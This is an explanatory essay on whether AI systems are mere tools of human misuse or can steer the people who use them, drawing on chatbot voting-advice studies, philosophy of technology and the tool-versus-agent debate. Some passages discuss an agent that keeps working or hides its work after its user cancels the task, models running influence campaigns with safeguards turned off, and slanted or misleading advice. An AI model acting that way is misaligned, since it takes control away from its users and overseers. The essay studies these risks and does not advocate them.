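# Are AI systems only tools of human misuse, or can they direct the people who use them?

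## The question and the parties involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, advise and carry out tasks for much of the public, and people who study these systems disagree about how they cause harm. Some see an AI system as a tool and attribute the harm to people who use it to manipulate elections or spread falsehoods. Others think a capable system can also shape what its users believe, choose and want, even when nobody means to misuse it.

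The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued the opposing view at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas AI is a knife that makes the decision itself. He added that before long "most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine" (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already rejected an earlier version of his claim, which Harari made on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. Margaryan answered that AI is a tool and that only humans have agency, because agency requires forethought and intention.

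Harari's knife comparison is about what AI is, while his remark about words is about where people's thoughts come from, and either could be true without the other. Margaryan replies mainly to the knife comparison. She concedes much about influence, warning that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them, and so lose some of their autonomy. A reader could accept her whole account of agency and still worry about how chatbots affect the people who consult them, since even things without intentions, such as books, can change people's minds.

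The two sides also tend to have different people in mind. When a campaign floods social media with fake posts, the campaign is the user, the person who converses with an AI system or gives it tasks. The voters who read the posts are targets, people whom someone else tries to influence with the system and who may never open a chatbot. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) treats the two separately. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, forbids deceptive political campaigns and tests its models in simulated conversations where an abuser asks step by step for help with fake personas and fabricated content. In the spring of 2026, two of its models responded appropriately 90 and 94 percent of the time. Appropriate responses every time would protect targets, but they would show little about how the models treat a user who only wants advice. Anthropic's standard for users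 is that answers should help people reach their own conclusions and not "steer them toward a particular viewpoint".

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in the United States, conducted in February 2026. It found that 49 percent use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024 (when the question was slightly different), and that 24 percent use them every day. Among all adults, 42 percent use chatbots to search for information, 20 percent to get medical advice and 13 percent to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. This is more than the share who use chatbots, so AI-written answers also reach people who would not think of themselves as users.

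### How a chatbot comes to recommend a candidate

Some of those users asked for help with voting in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude gave no recommendation at first. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. In the mayoral race, she wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman.

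A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by predicting how a text would most probably continue (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*). Developers build the model in stages. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and repeatedly adjust them so that the network gets better at guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. At this point the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions.

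Next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developers use these marks to train another model to predict how a person would score any answer. The language model then produces answers, the scoring model grades them, and the developers' software adjusts the language model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the score need not depend on anyone's taste. Anthropic also rewards responses that express a chosen set of values and traits. Nobody has to write down what the model should answer about the mayor of Los Angeles at any stage. The developers choose the text, the guidelines for raters and the scoring, and the answers about Bass and Raman result from millions of small adjustments that no person reviews one by one.

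Developers also guide a trained model with standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt. They place this text before whatever the user types, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's system prompt includes directions on political neutrality in every conversation on its website. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that when instructions conflict, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ranks above the businesses that build products on its models, and those businesses generally rank above users. Here, "developer" means either a company that trains a model or one that writes standing instructions for it.

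A chatbot returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, contrasted chatbots with systems that can use tools and take actions in the world, which engineers call agents. Typically, the model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, and other software runs it and returns the result. The model then writes the next command, and the process repeats until the task is done. A chatbot could tell Taylor that Bass is the safer choice. An agent could also read the records of every candidate on the ballot, fill in a sample ballot and add the election to her calendar. An agent in this sense selects actions to pursue a goal, but the definition leaves open whether the goal is its own.

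### Who could have set the direction

According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, Gabriel treats the alignment of an AI system as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society. For the narrower question of who directed a piece of advice, it helps to distinguish instead between the user, an outside abuser, the developer, the training process and the system itself. Any of these could have directed the advice to vote for Bass.

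Taylor set much of the direction herself. She brought her progressive politics and the aim of keeping Pratt out, and a chatbot that only worked out what followed from them would have served her. She left open the choice between Bass and Raman. Users also supply direction without meaning to. Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioural effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) that a chatbot may select material that pushes people further the way they already lean: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." In that case the user sets the direction, but perhaps not how far they move in it.

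An outside abuser would have to reach Taylor through the chatbot, which is possible because chatbots draw on material from the web. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots pick up more readily, such as bullet points. This is ordinary campaigning if the material is true. Planting false claims about Raman in the same way would be misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Taylor would then be both a user of the chatbot and a target of the misuse.

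The developer could influence Taylor more directly by writing a preference for Bass into the standing instructions, and she would probably never know. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) calls ChatGPT "a tool for people to engage with big ideas" and promises a design that does not conceal facts or viewpoints to nudge users. Calling it a tool does little to settle whether it can direct users, since the promise makes sense only if OpenAI could nudge them. Developers also direct users in less obvious ways. Anthropic trained Claude to avoid answering political questions that could expose a bias, and after Claude's first refusal Taylor reworded her question to ask about progressive groups.

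Training can also lead AI systems to direct their users without anyone having chosen this. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56 percent of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the share was over 80 percent, according to the authority's statement in Security Management, a Dutch trade publication. Several smaller parties almost never came first, even when the voter's answers matched their positions exactly. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, relays the authority's judgement that the bias was clear but "not deliberately" produced.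 That seems right, since the makers of rival chatbots had no obvious reason to all favour the same two parties from opposite sides of Dutch politics. Their models probably learned from similar text.

Atkinson and Saproza measured such a slant more closely. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the German election of 2025. The data covered three issues (taxes and social spending, immigration, climate) and how much each issue mattered to the voter, and Gemini had to name a party for every one of them. As a yardstick the researchers computed how far each voter stood from each party *j*, in effect:

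distance to party *j* = Σ *w*ᵢ · |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, on a scale from 1 to 11, *z*ᵢⱼ is where experts place the party on that issue, and *w*ᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. A two-point gap on an issue with an importance of 5 therefore adds ten to the total. The party with the smallest total best matches the voter's own answers.

Gemini agreed with the benchmark formula for just under 70 percent of the voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, compared with the formula's 19 percent, and the far-left Die Linke to 2 percent, compared with 5 percent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, so Gemini mostly moved voters who were already on the right further right. The formula is debatable because it relies on three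 issues and on experts' opinions of the parties.

Atkinson and Saproza can only guess at the cause. The AfD may appear more often in the training text, or the model may place the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do. Developers also impose values on their models, and Atkinson and Saproza write that the effect of those values on party recommendations is "all but impossible to trace". An outsider therefore cannot easily separate the developer's influence from that of the training process. The distinction still matters for deciding who is to blame and how to fix the problem. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its own published rules. This can happen even when a company keeps every promise about its standing instructions.

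The remaining possible source is the model itself, which would have to favour Bass because her victory served some aim of its own. A slant cannot show this, since training could leave the same slant in a model with no aims. Stronger evidence would be a model that held to one outcome while changing its means, for instance by meeting every objection to Bass with a new argument and, when its instructions forbade recommendations, leaving out facts in Raman's favour. In a related test, Anthropic examined whether models can plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. When the safeguards were off, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half, although Anthropic judged in April 2026 that they would still need substantial human direction. Because the testers set the tasks,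 the results are evidence of what the models can do, but do not show whether a model would start such a campaign for reasons of its own.

### Steering and directing

Steering means moving a person's beliefs, choices or goals in a direction that the person did not set. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly when it lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the principles for its models. The wider definition includes the Dutch chatbots, which very likely had no agenda but could still have led voters who took their advice to the wrong party. It also includes steering that benefits people. If the German voters had followed Gemini's advice, just over half would have moved to a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen, and about 12 percent would have moved further away.

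Directing is the strong form of steering, in which the system's output regularly determines what the person does. Neither definition requires the system to be an agent. Even if Margaryan is right that AI has no agency, a company could use it to direct millions of people, or it could direct them because of an accident in its training. And users might ignore most of what AI recommends even if Harari is right that, unlike a knife, it is an agent.

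Evidence of steering has to show that the output departs from what the person's own criteria imply, and that the person's beliefs or choices change as a result. The Dutch and German tests examined only the output, since no voter in either test read the advice and acted on it. To test for a change, researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot or to none, or to versions with opposite slants, and compare their beliefs and choices afterwards. If people who started with the same views end up with different beliefs or choices, the chatbot has steered at least some of them, regardless of who or what introduced the slant.

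It is harder to establish that an AI system directed its user. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, told the reporters that he uploaded his ballot to Claude, narrowed the field to two and asked how to vote strategically. He said he had filled in the whole ballot within half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore cut his research from about twenty hours to one. AI may have directed both men, but their speed does not prove it, and Powers checked some of the links before he voted. A match between advice and vote also proves little, because for just over a third of the German voters, Gemini named the party they had already voted for without its help.

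Evidence that an AI system directs a person would come from a series of decisions in which its advice differs from the person's own earlier judgement or is plainly bad. If the person follows the advice in most of these decisions, and acts differently when researchers change it, then the advice is determining what the person does. A user who accepts a hundred good recommendations in a row may just have a good adviser, and only a bad recommendation would show whether the user was still judging them.

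## Tools and agents

A tool is a thing that serves aims set by whoever uses it. The same object can therefore be a tool for some people and not for others. A gambler operates a slot machine, but the odds serve the casino, so the machine is mainly the casino's tool. A thing can also serve someone's aims while affecting them in other ways. A bathroom scale helps a dieter who wants to be healthier, but it may also lead the dieter to care more about the number than about health.

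People who call AI "only a tool" usually have in mind an argument they seldom state: AI systems are tools, and tools add nothing to the aims and choices of the people who use them, so whenever an AI system moves someone in some direction, a person must have set that direction. Most AI systems in use are plausibly tools, but it is much more doubtful that tools add nothing to their users' aims and choices.

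### Whether tools are neutral

According to the value-neutrality thesis, only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. Harari's example of a knife that can make a salad or kill someone is typical. Most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis, but Joseph Pitt defended it at length. In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), he argues that only people have values, because a value is a preference about how things should be that moves someone to act. He grants that engineers make value-laden choices throughout a design, but argues that the drawings of a road bridge show heights and widths, not values. He adds that a large project involves so many people with different aims that nobody could say whose values the finished structure contains.

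Pitt chose a bridge because of the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority". Winner's most famous example was the bridges over Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the public beach. In 1999, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper called the story an urban legend and pointed to evidence that buses did run to the beach. Even if the story were true, Pitt could answer that the prejudice was in Moses rather than in the bridges.

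Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is harder to answer in this way. University of California researchers developed the machine, which was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers. He saw "an obvious wisdom" in the view that the social and economic system around a technology matters more than the technology. But he thought this view went too far when it ignored the machine altogether, since a cheap harvester would have had different effects in the same economy.

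The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a device can change the goals of the person who uses it. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people do. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may, with a gun in hand, come to want to kill, a goal that arises only when person and gun are combined. Latour also gave the example of a speed bump. A driver who ought to slow down for the sake of pedestrians slows down to protect the car's suspension, so the bump changes both the driver's behaviour and the reason for it.

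Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who co-edited the volume containing Pitt's chapter, added that devices change what people see. His *Moralizing Technology* (2011) discusses ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A scan shows the fetus apart from the mother's body and measures it against norms, so it presents the fetus as a possible patient. It can also reveal a raised risk of Down's syndrome. The scan does not favour any answer, but expectant parents then face a decision about the pregnancy that earlier generations never had. Parents who decline the scan have also made a choice.

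These objections do not refute Pitt, because he and his critics are partly addressing different questions. Pitt's claim is about where values are, so he can accept that speed bumps slow drivers down and still deny that a speed bump values safety. The argument that AI is only a tool depends on a stronger claim, that a tool leaves its user's choices unchanged, which Pitt's thesis does not imply. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* makes a similar concession when it accepts that people do the killing but adds that "guns can habituate people to killing". That claim about gun owners' habits could turn out to be false, but speed bumps and ultrasound scans would still show that some tools change what their users do.

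Design also makes some uses far more likely than others. *How guns change people* (2012) points out that a gun could serve as a shovel or even help to make pancakes, but hardly anyone will use it that way. A chatbot is less specialised, since the same system drafts letters and explains tax law, but its design still favours one form of answer. It responds in fluent, finished prose, usually with one main recommendation, and a user who wants a list of considerations has to ask for it. A search engine's page of ten links invites comparison more than a single answer does, even when the answer rests on the same ten pages.

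A tool can shape its user, so calling AI "only a tool" does not rule out that it directs people, though it does not show that it does. Unlike a speed bump, which has the same effect on every car, a chatbot has an effect that depends on what it writes to each person.

### Three definitions of an agent

Margaryan and Harari disagree about whether AI is an agent, and part of their disagreement is about what "agent" means. Margaryan uses a humanist definition, on which an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, nearly the same terms the psychologist Albert Bandura used to describe human agency. Forethought means imagining possible futures and letting them guide present actions, and intentionality means forming plans and committing to them. Self-reactiveness is the ability to hold one's conduct to one's own standards and correct it. Self-reflexivity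 is the ability to examine one's own thoughts, including whether one's aims are worth having. Margaryan writes that machines "currently" lack these features, so a future machine could be an agent under her definition.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described different ways to predict what something will do. One can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts or, more easily, from its design, by assuming that it will ring when set to. For other things, it works better to ask what they believe and want, and then what a rational being with those beliefs and wants would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He thought that a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is would be pointless, because everyone already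 knows it will stay there.

The functional definition of an agent is a system that selects actions to pursue a goal. A practical test is to block the system's usual way of reaching the goal and see whether it finds another. The definition does not require the system to understand anything.

The three definitions give different verdicts on familiar devices.

| | Humanist definition | Intentional stance | Functional definition |
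|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | No | No, it predicts nothing new | No |
| Thermostat | No | Barely, since its design predicts as much | Minimally, with one goal and two actions |
| Satnav | No | Yes, for its choice of routes | Yes, if showing a route counts as an action |
| Chess program | No | Yes | Yes, within the game |
| Chatbot | No | Yes, but its apparent goals change with its instructions | Sometimes, mainly in longer conversations |
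| Task-performing agent | No, though it comes closest | Yes | Yes |

The functional definition of agency can require very little. A thermostat counts as pursuing a goal in the thinnest sense, because it switches the heating on when a room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and tries nothing else. A satnav does better, because after a missed turn it computes a new route to the same destination. Anyone who warns that AI is an agent therefore needs a richer definition, or at least has to say how much agency a system has. *AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a spectrum and places a chess program low on it, because the program chooses moves to win but makes no long-range plans outside the game.

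Chess programs were one of Dennett's favourite examples. Nobody can predict a strong program's next move by tracing millions of calculations, but a good player can often predict it by asking which move is best. The program also seems to have forethought, because it examines positions many moves ahead. Margaryan could reply that the program calculates on behalf of its programmers, who wanted it to win. Chess programs do not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

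Whether a chatbot passes the functional test depends on the conversation. If a user asks for the case for a wealth tax and then the case against it, the chatbot will argue both sides equally well. An observer can predict each answer by assuming the chatbot has a goal, but that goal lasts only as long as the request. If a campaign instructs the chatbot to win over a sceptical voter in twenty messages, the chatbot can answer each objection with a new argument, and it then passes the test.

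The definitions conflict most over agents that perform tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. It drafts a plan, changes some code and runs the tests. When one still fails, it tries something else, and it may then reread its work and correct a mistake. This resembles planning, commitment and self-correction, and the agent can also write a paragraph about whether the task was sensible. A defender of the humanist definition would call these imitations, because the standards come from the user and nothing matters to the system. Someone who accepts the functional definition would ask what planning could be besides making and revising plans. Watching the agent for longer would not end this disagreement, since both sides expect it to behave the same way.

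An agent that performs tasks can still be a tool, since tools serve a user's aims, agents select actions towards a goal, and one thing can do both. A human assistant who books an employer's flights is an agent on all three definitions and still serves the employer's aims. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong doubted that machines can be divided into agents, which have their own goals, and tools, which get theirs from other people. A tool ordered to reach a goal and an agent programmed with the same goal may run the same code. Where a goal came from is also a poor test for people, since evolution and upbringing gave them many of theirs.

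A more useful test is whether the system stops when the user cancels the task. If it does, it was an agent working as the user's tool. If it carries on, or hides its work so that it can carry on, it is no longer that user's tool. It might still be the developer's tool, if the developer instructed it to continue, or it might be pursuing an aim it acquired in training.

### Directing people without agency or consciousness

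A traffic light directs drivers in the plain sense that they stop when it turns red, although it fails the humanist definition and nobody thinks it is conscious. One could object that the city's traffic engineers do the directing and the light only carries their signal, which is right for traffic lights. But suppose a mapping company mistakenly listed a closed bridge as open, and a satnav sent a hundred drivers to it. Neither the drivers nor the company wanted that. Someone who insists that directing requires a director would have to say that nobody directed the drivers, even though they went to the bridge because of what the satnav displayed.

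A satnav can also lead people somewhere that none of them would choose when its data are correct. The essayist Gwern Branwen observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that route planners only list routes, but that so many drivers follow the lists that they become "appendages" of the tool. Traffic can then get worse for everyone, through an effect called Braess's paradox. Suppose that 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Both routes include a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* cars use it. The northern route begins with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its narrow road. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes:

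2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Now the satnav finds a back street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. The first driver to use it needs only about 40 minutes, so the satnav recommends it to everyone. Once all 4,000 drivers take both narrow roads, each trip takes:

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

A driver who goes back to either old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so the back street is still the right recommendation for each driver. Every recommendation served the aim of the driver who received it, but together the recommendations added 15 minutes to each driver's trip. Neither the satnav nor anyone else had the goal of slowing the city down.

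A system can therefore direct a person without agency or consciousness. Agency still matters because it affects how easily the person can resist. A driver who distrusts the satnav can ignore it, and it will only compute another route. A system whose goal is to get the user to make a particular choice can respond to resistance by changing its argument or tone. An agent can also change the user's situation, for instance by booking the hotel it recommended, so that refusing takes more effort than accepting.

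A sentence on a screen has the same effect on a reader whether or not the system that produced it is conscious. The reader's beliefs about the system can change that effect, though. Someone who thinks a chatbot cares about them may trust its advice more, even if the belief is false. Consciousness matters for other questions, such as whether a system deserves blame or whether people could wrong it.

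### The proposal to build AI as a tool

If agency makes influence harder to resist, developers could try to build AI without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to ensure that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better, had goals friendly to humans. Karnofsky objected that an AGI might not need goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of the critique, uses Google Maps as a model for such a system. The program has no goal that tricking users would serve. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and users can change the settings or ignore the result.

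Karnofsky described the difference as one between two sets of instructions. Both begin with the same calculation, which finds the action *A* that would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*:

*A*\* = the action *A* with the highest value of *P*(*A*, *D*)

An agent then carries out *A*\*, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the next-best options, and leaves the decision to a person. Karnofsky noted that almost all existing software could run in this "tool mode", and thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He was less sure that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in every form of intelligence.

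Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend that a person collect more. Another objection was that programmers might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He wrote that such programmers would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly goals, so society would need security measures against them more than it would need the theory.

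Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had already argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and where to look. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he told Karnofsky that building a tool AI would be far from trivial and that AGI would not obviously take that form. Other critics asked how well a person can check the tool's plans. In *Tools versus agents*, a tool has to prevent human suffering. One of its plans is to kill everyone, and another is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anybody would reject the first plan, but a thousand others could have serious drawbacks that no reader notices. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a plan's summary might leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive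 light. A tool can do this without any intention to deceive, if nobody specified which consequences the summary has to include.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool that gives honest advice on how to reach a goal may recommend that the user let it act on its own. The best plan uses all available resources efficiently, and the AI itself is one of the user's most valuable resources. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the argument also applies to a program with no desires. If the argument is right, a tool could regularly advise its users to hand over more of their decisions because that would be efficient.

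Gwern's essay, which he first published in 2016, concentrates on why tools would not stay tools. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose an AI system spends 30 seconds preparing a decision and a person spends 30 seconds approving it, so *p* is 0.5. Making the AI ten times faster speeds up the whole process only about 1.8 times, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double its speed. As the AI gets faster, the person's approval takes up a larger share of the total time, and a competitor who drops that step wins. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for people to approve each trade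 cannot make money.

People who check an AI system's work may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and players contributed mainly by preparing openings. He expects the same wherever people supervise a system that is better than they are, because people check less as they trust it more.

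Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from a fixed collection of games. It became superhuman only when it played against itself and explored positions not found in human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only communicate, so it should be able to match any tool. That holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

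Since then, agents have spread much as the economic argument predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies try to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. The argument about intelligence was less accurate, because language models acquired their broad knowledge from a mostly fixed collection of text, which is closer to the method Gwern considered inferior. Both that training and the reinforcement learning that followed contributed to today's agents.

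Karnofsky was right that the calculation and the execution can stay separate. A developer can make the software that runs a model's commands wait for a person's approval. The tool mode therefore still exists as a setting, and people switch it off because approving every step is slow. He did not foresee how hard the calculation would be to inspect. Google Maps can list its routes with a travel time for each, but a language model has no comparable list of actions and scores to show the user. It can write an explanation of its advice, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not match what produced the advice.

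A deeper problem is that tool mode, which keeps a person in charge of the final step, does less to protect that person from the system's influence than to protect the world from its actions. Karnofsky assumed that displaying a result is harmless compared with acting on it, but for a system that scores its possible messages by how people respond to them, displaying a message *is* the action. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to a reinforcement-learning method for choosing recommendations. Such a system only shows suggestions, but it picks them for their effect on the viewer. Chatbots are an intermediate case. Developers train them towards answers that human raters prefer, so the way they present a result is also optimised.

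### "Tool" as a design aim

A more modest version of Karnofsky's hope now appears as a standard for how agents should behave. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, sets out how the company's own MAI models should act. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* had already described the superintelligence the company wanted to build as tending "towards the domain specific", rather than as an unlimited entity with high autonomy.

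Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that Microsoft's draft code requires AI to remain subordinate to humanity. Models must work within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their own goals. Any AI systems they delegate work to must follow safety limits that are at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down. Hennis (2026) describes further rules in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, and a model needs new authorisation to continue past it. Text that a model finds on a web page or receives from another AI system has no authority over it by default, which should make it harder for outsiders to take control of the model by planting instructions. A model must also fail a task if completing it would require seriously violating the code.

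Such rules make sense only for a system that selects actions, delegates work and could carry on after its user wanted it to stop. That system is an agent on the functional definition, and Microsoft AI advertises one of the models that the code will cover, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, as "agentic". Under the draft, the agent must give up a goal when an authorised person says so, which is meant to make it serve as a tool.

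Hennis notes that Microsoft is not yet using the draft to train its models, and that the draft will not apply to other companies' models merely because Microsoft hosts them. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft calls the code a north star and does not guarantee how models behave now.

If future models followed the draft code perfectly, they would be much easier to stop, but their users would not necessarily direct them. The code ranks first, the policies of the operators who build products on the models come second, and users' preferences come third. So an MAI model would be a tool controlled by several parties, and the user would have the least control. The draft also bans deceptive ways of evading human oversight. A model could obey that ban and every shutdown order and still give thousands of voters advice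 slanted like the Dutch chatbots'. Nobody would have a reason to shut it down until someone had measured the slant.

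## Human misuse as the source of harm

A swindler misuses a chatbot by having it write charming letters that trick pensioners into handing over their savings. The swindler intends the harm and chooses the victims, and the chatbot writes the letters faster than the swindler could.

Plenty of harm involving AI does not come from human misuse. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain one reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. One of the clues the tool used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such a prescription predicts sepsis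 very well, but a doctor who has written one no longer needs a warning. Nobody wanted patients to go undiagnosed, so this was an accident.

Harm can also come from a product that works as its maker designed it, even when no user abuses it. For example, a social media company may rank posts by how long they hold people's attention. If the posts that do this best also make people angry or miserable, the company tolerates that harm to keep their attention.

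These cases differ in what people wanted and knew, though the system may do the same thing in all of them. Some lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot made up. If a lawyer trusted the chatbot and did not check, the false citations were a careless accident. Filing the same brief would be misuse if the lawyer knew the cases were fake and hoped the judge would not look them up. A company can also move from accident towards misuse if it learns that its feed makes teenagers miserable and keeps the feed anyway. It has then accepted the harm, but this is still not misuse because the company does not aim to make them miserable.

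### The argument in premises

The view that AI harms people only as an instrument rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Present AI systems have no aims of their own.
2. The harms on record have human authors.
3. People and institutions will keep control of AI systems as the systems improve.
4. So the remedy for AI's harms lies with people and institutions.

The argument depends less on the claim about aims than on the claims about human authors and continued control. If AI systems had aims, institutions might still contain them, as they contain ambitious employees. And a system without aims can still do harm that nobody chose, as happened with the Dutch voting advice.

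The premise that harms involving AI have "human authors" needs a stricter reading than it usually gets. People built every AI system, so in a loose sense every such harm has human authors, and no evidence could count against the premise. It is an empirical claim only if it means that some person chose the direction the harm took. Frauds like Kramer's, in which one man picks the lie and the victims, would then support it, but a slant that arose unintentionally during training would not.

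### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor state this position most fully, though in a qualified form. Besides misuse, they discuss accidents, arms races, systems that act against their makers' intentions, and slow social harms such as inequality and the decline of the free press. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They call AI a normal technology, but they don't mean that it is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

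Narayanan and Kapoor present the phrase "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Different evidence is relevant to each of the three. The description would be wrong if today's systems already pursued aims that nobody had given them. The prediction could turn out wrong even if the description is right now. The prescription might still hold if both were wrong, because a society could decide to keep AI a tool after discovering that it does not stay one by itself.

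The prediction depends on the number of steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, and think each step gives people a chance to intervene.

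They hope people can keep control of AI systems through methods from older branches of engineering, rather than by approving everything a system does. They agree with Gwern that a person who has to approve everything either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a competitor who drops the approval step. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour. Engineers can build in circuit breakers that halt the system, and can give it access only to what its task requires. They also expect markets to help, since badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

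Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is an awkward case. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds did. Tracing a social ill to a feed is extremely hard, they explain, unlike tracing a crash to a car. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Political advice surely belongs with social media. If a chatbot moves a million people slightly to the right, there is no wreck or police report, and none of them has anything specific to complain about. So the premise that institutions will keep control is weakest where AI influences how people think.

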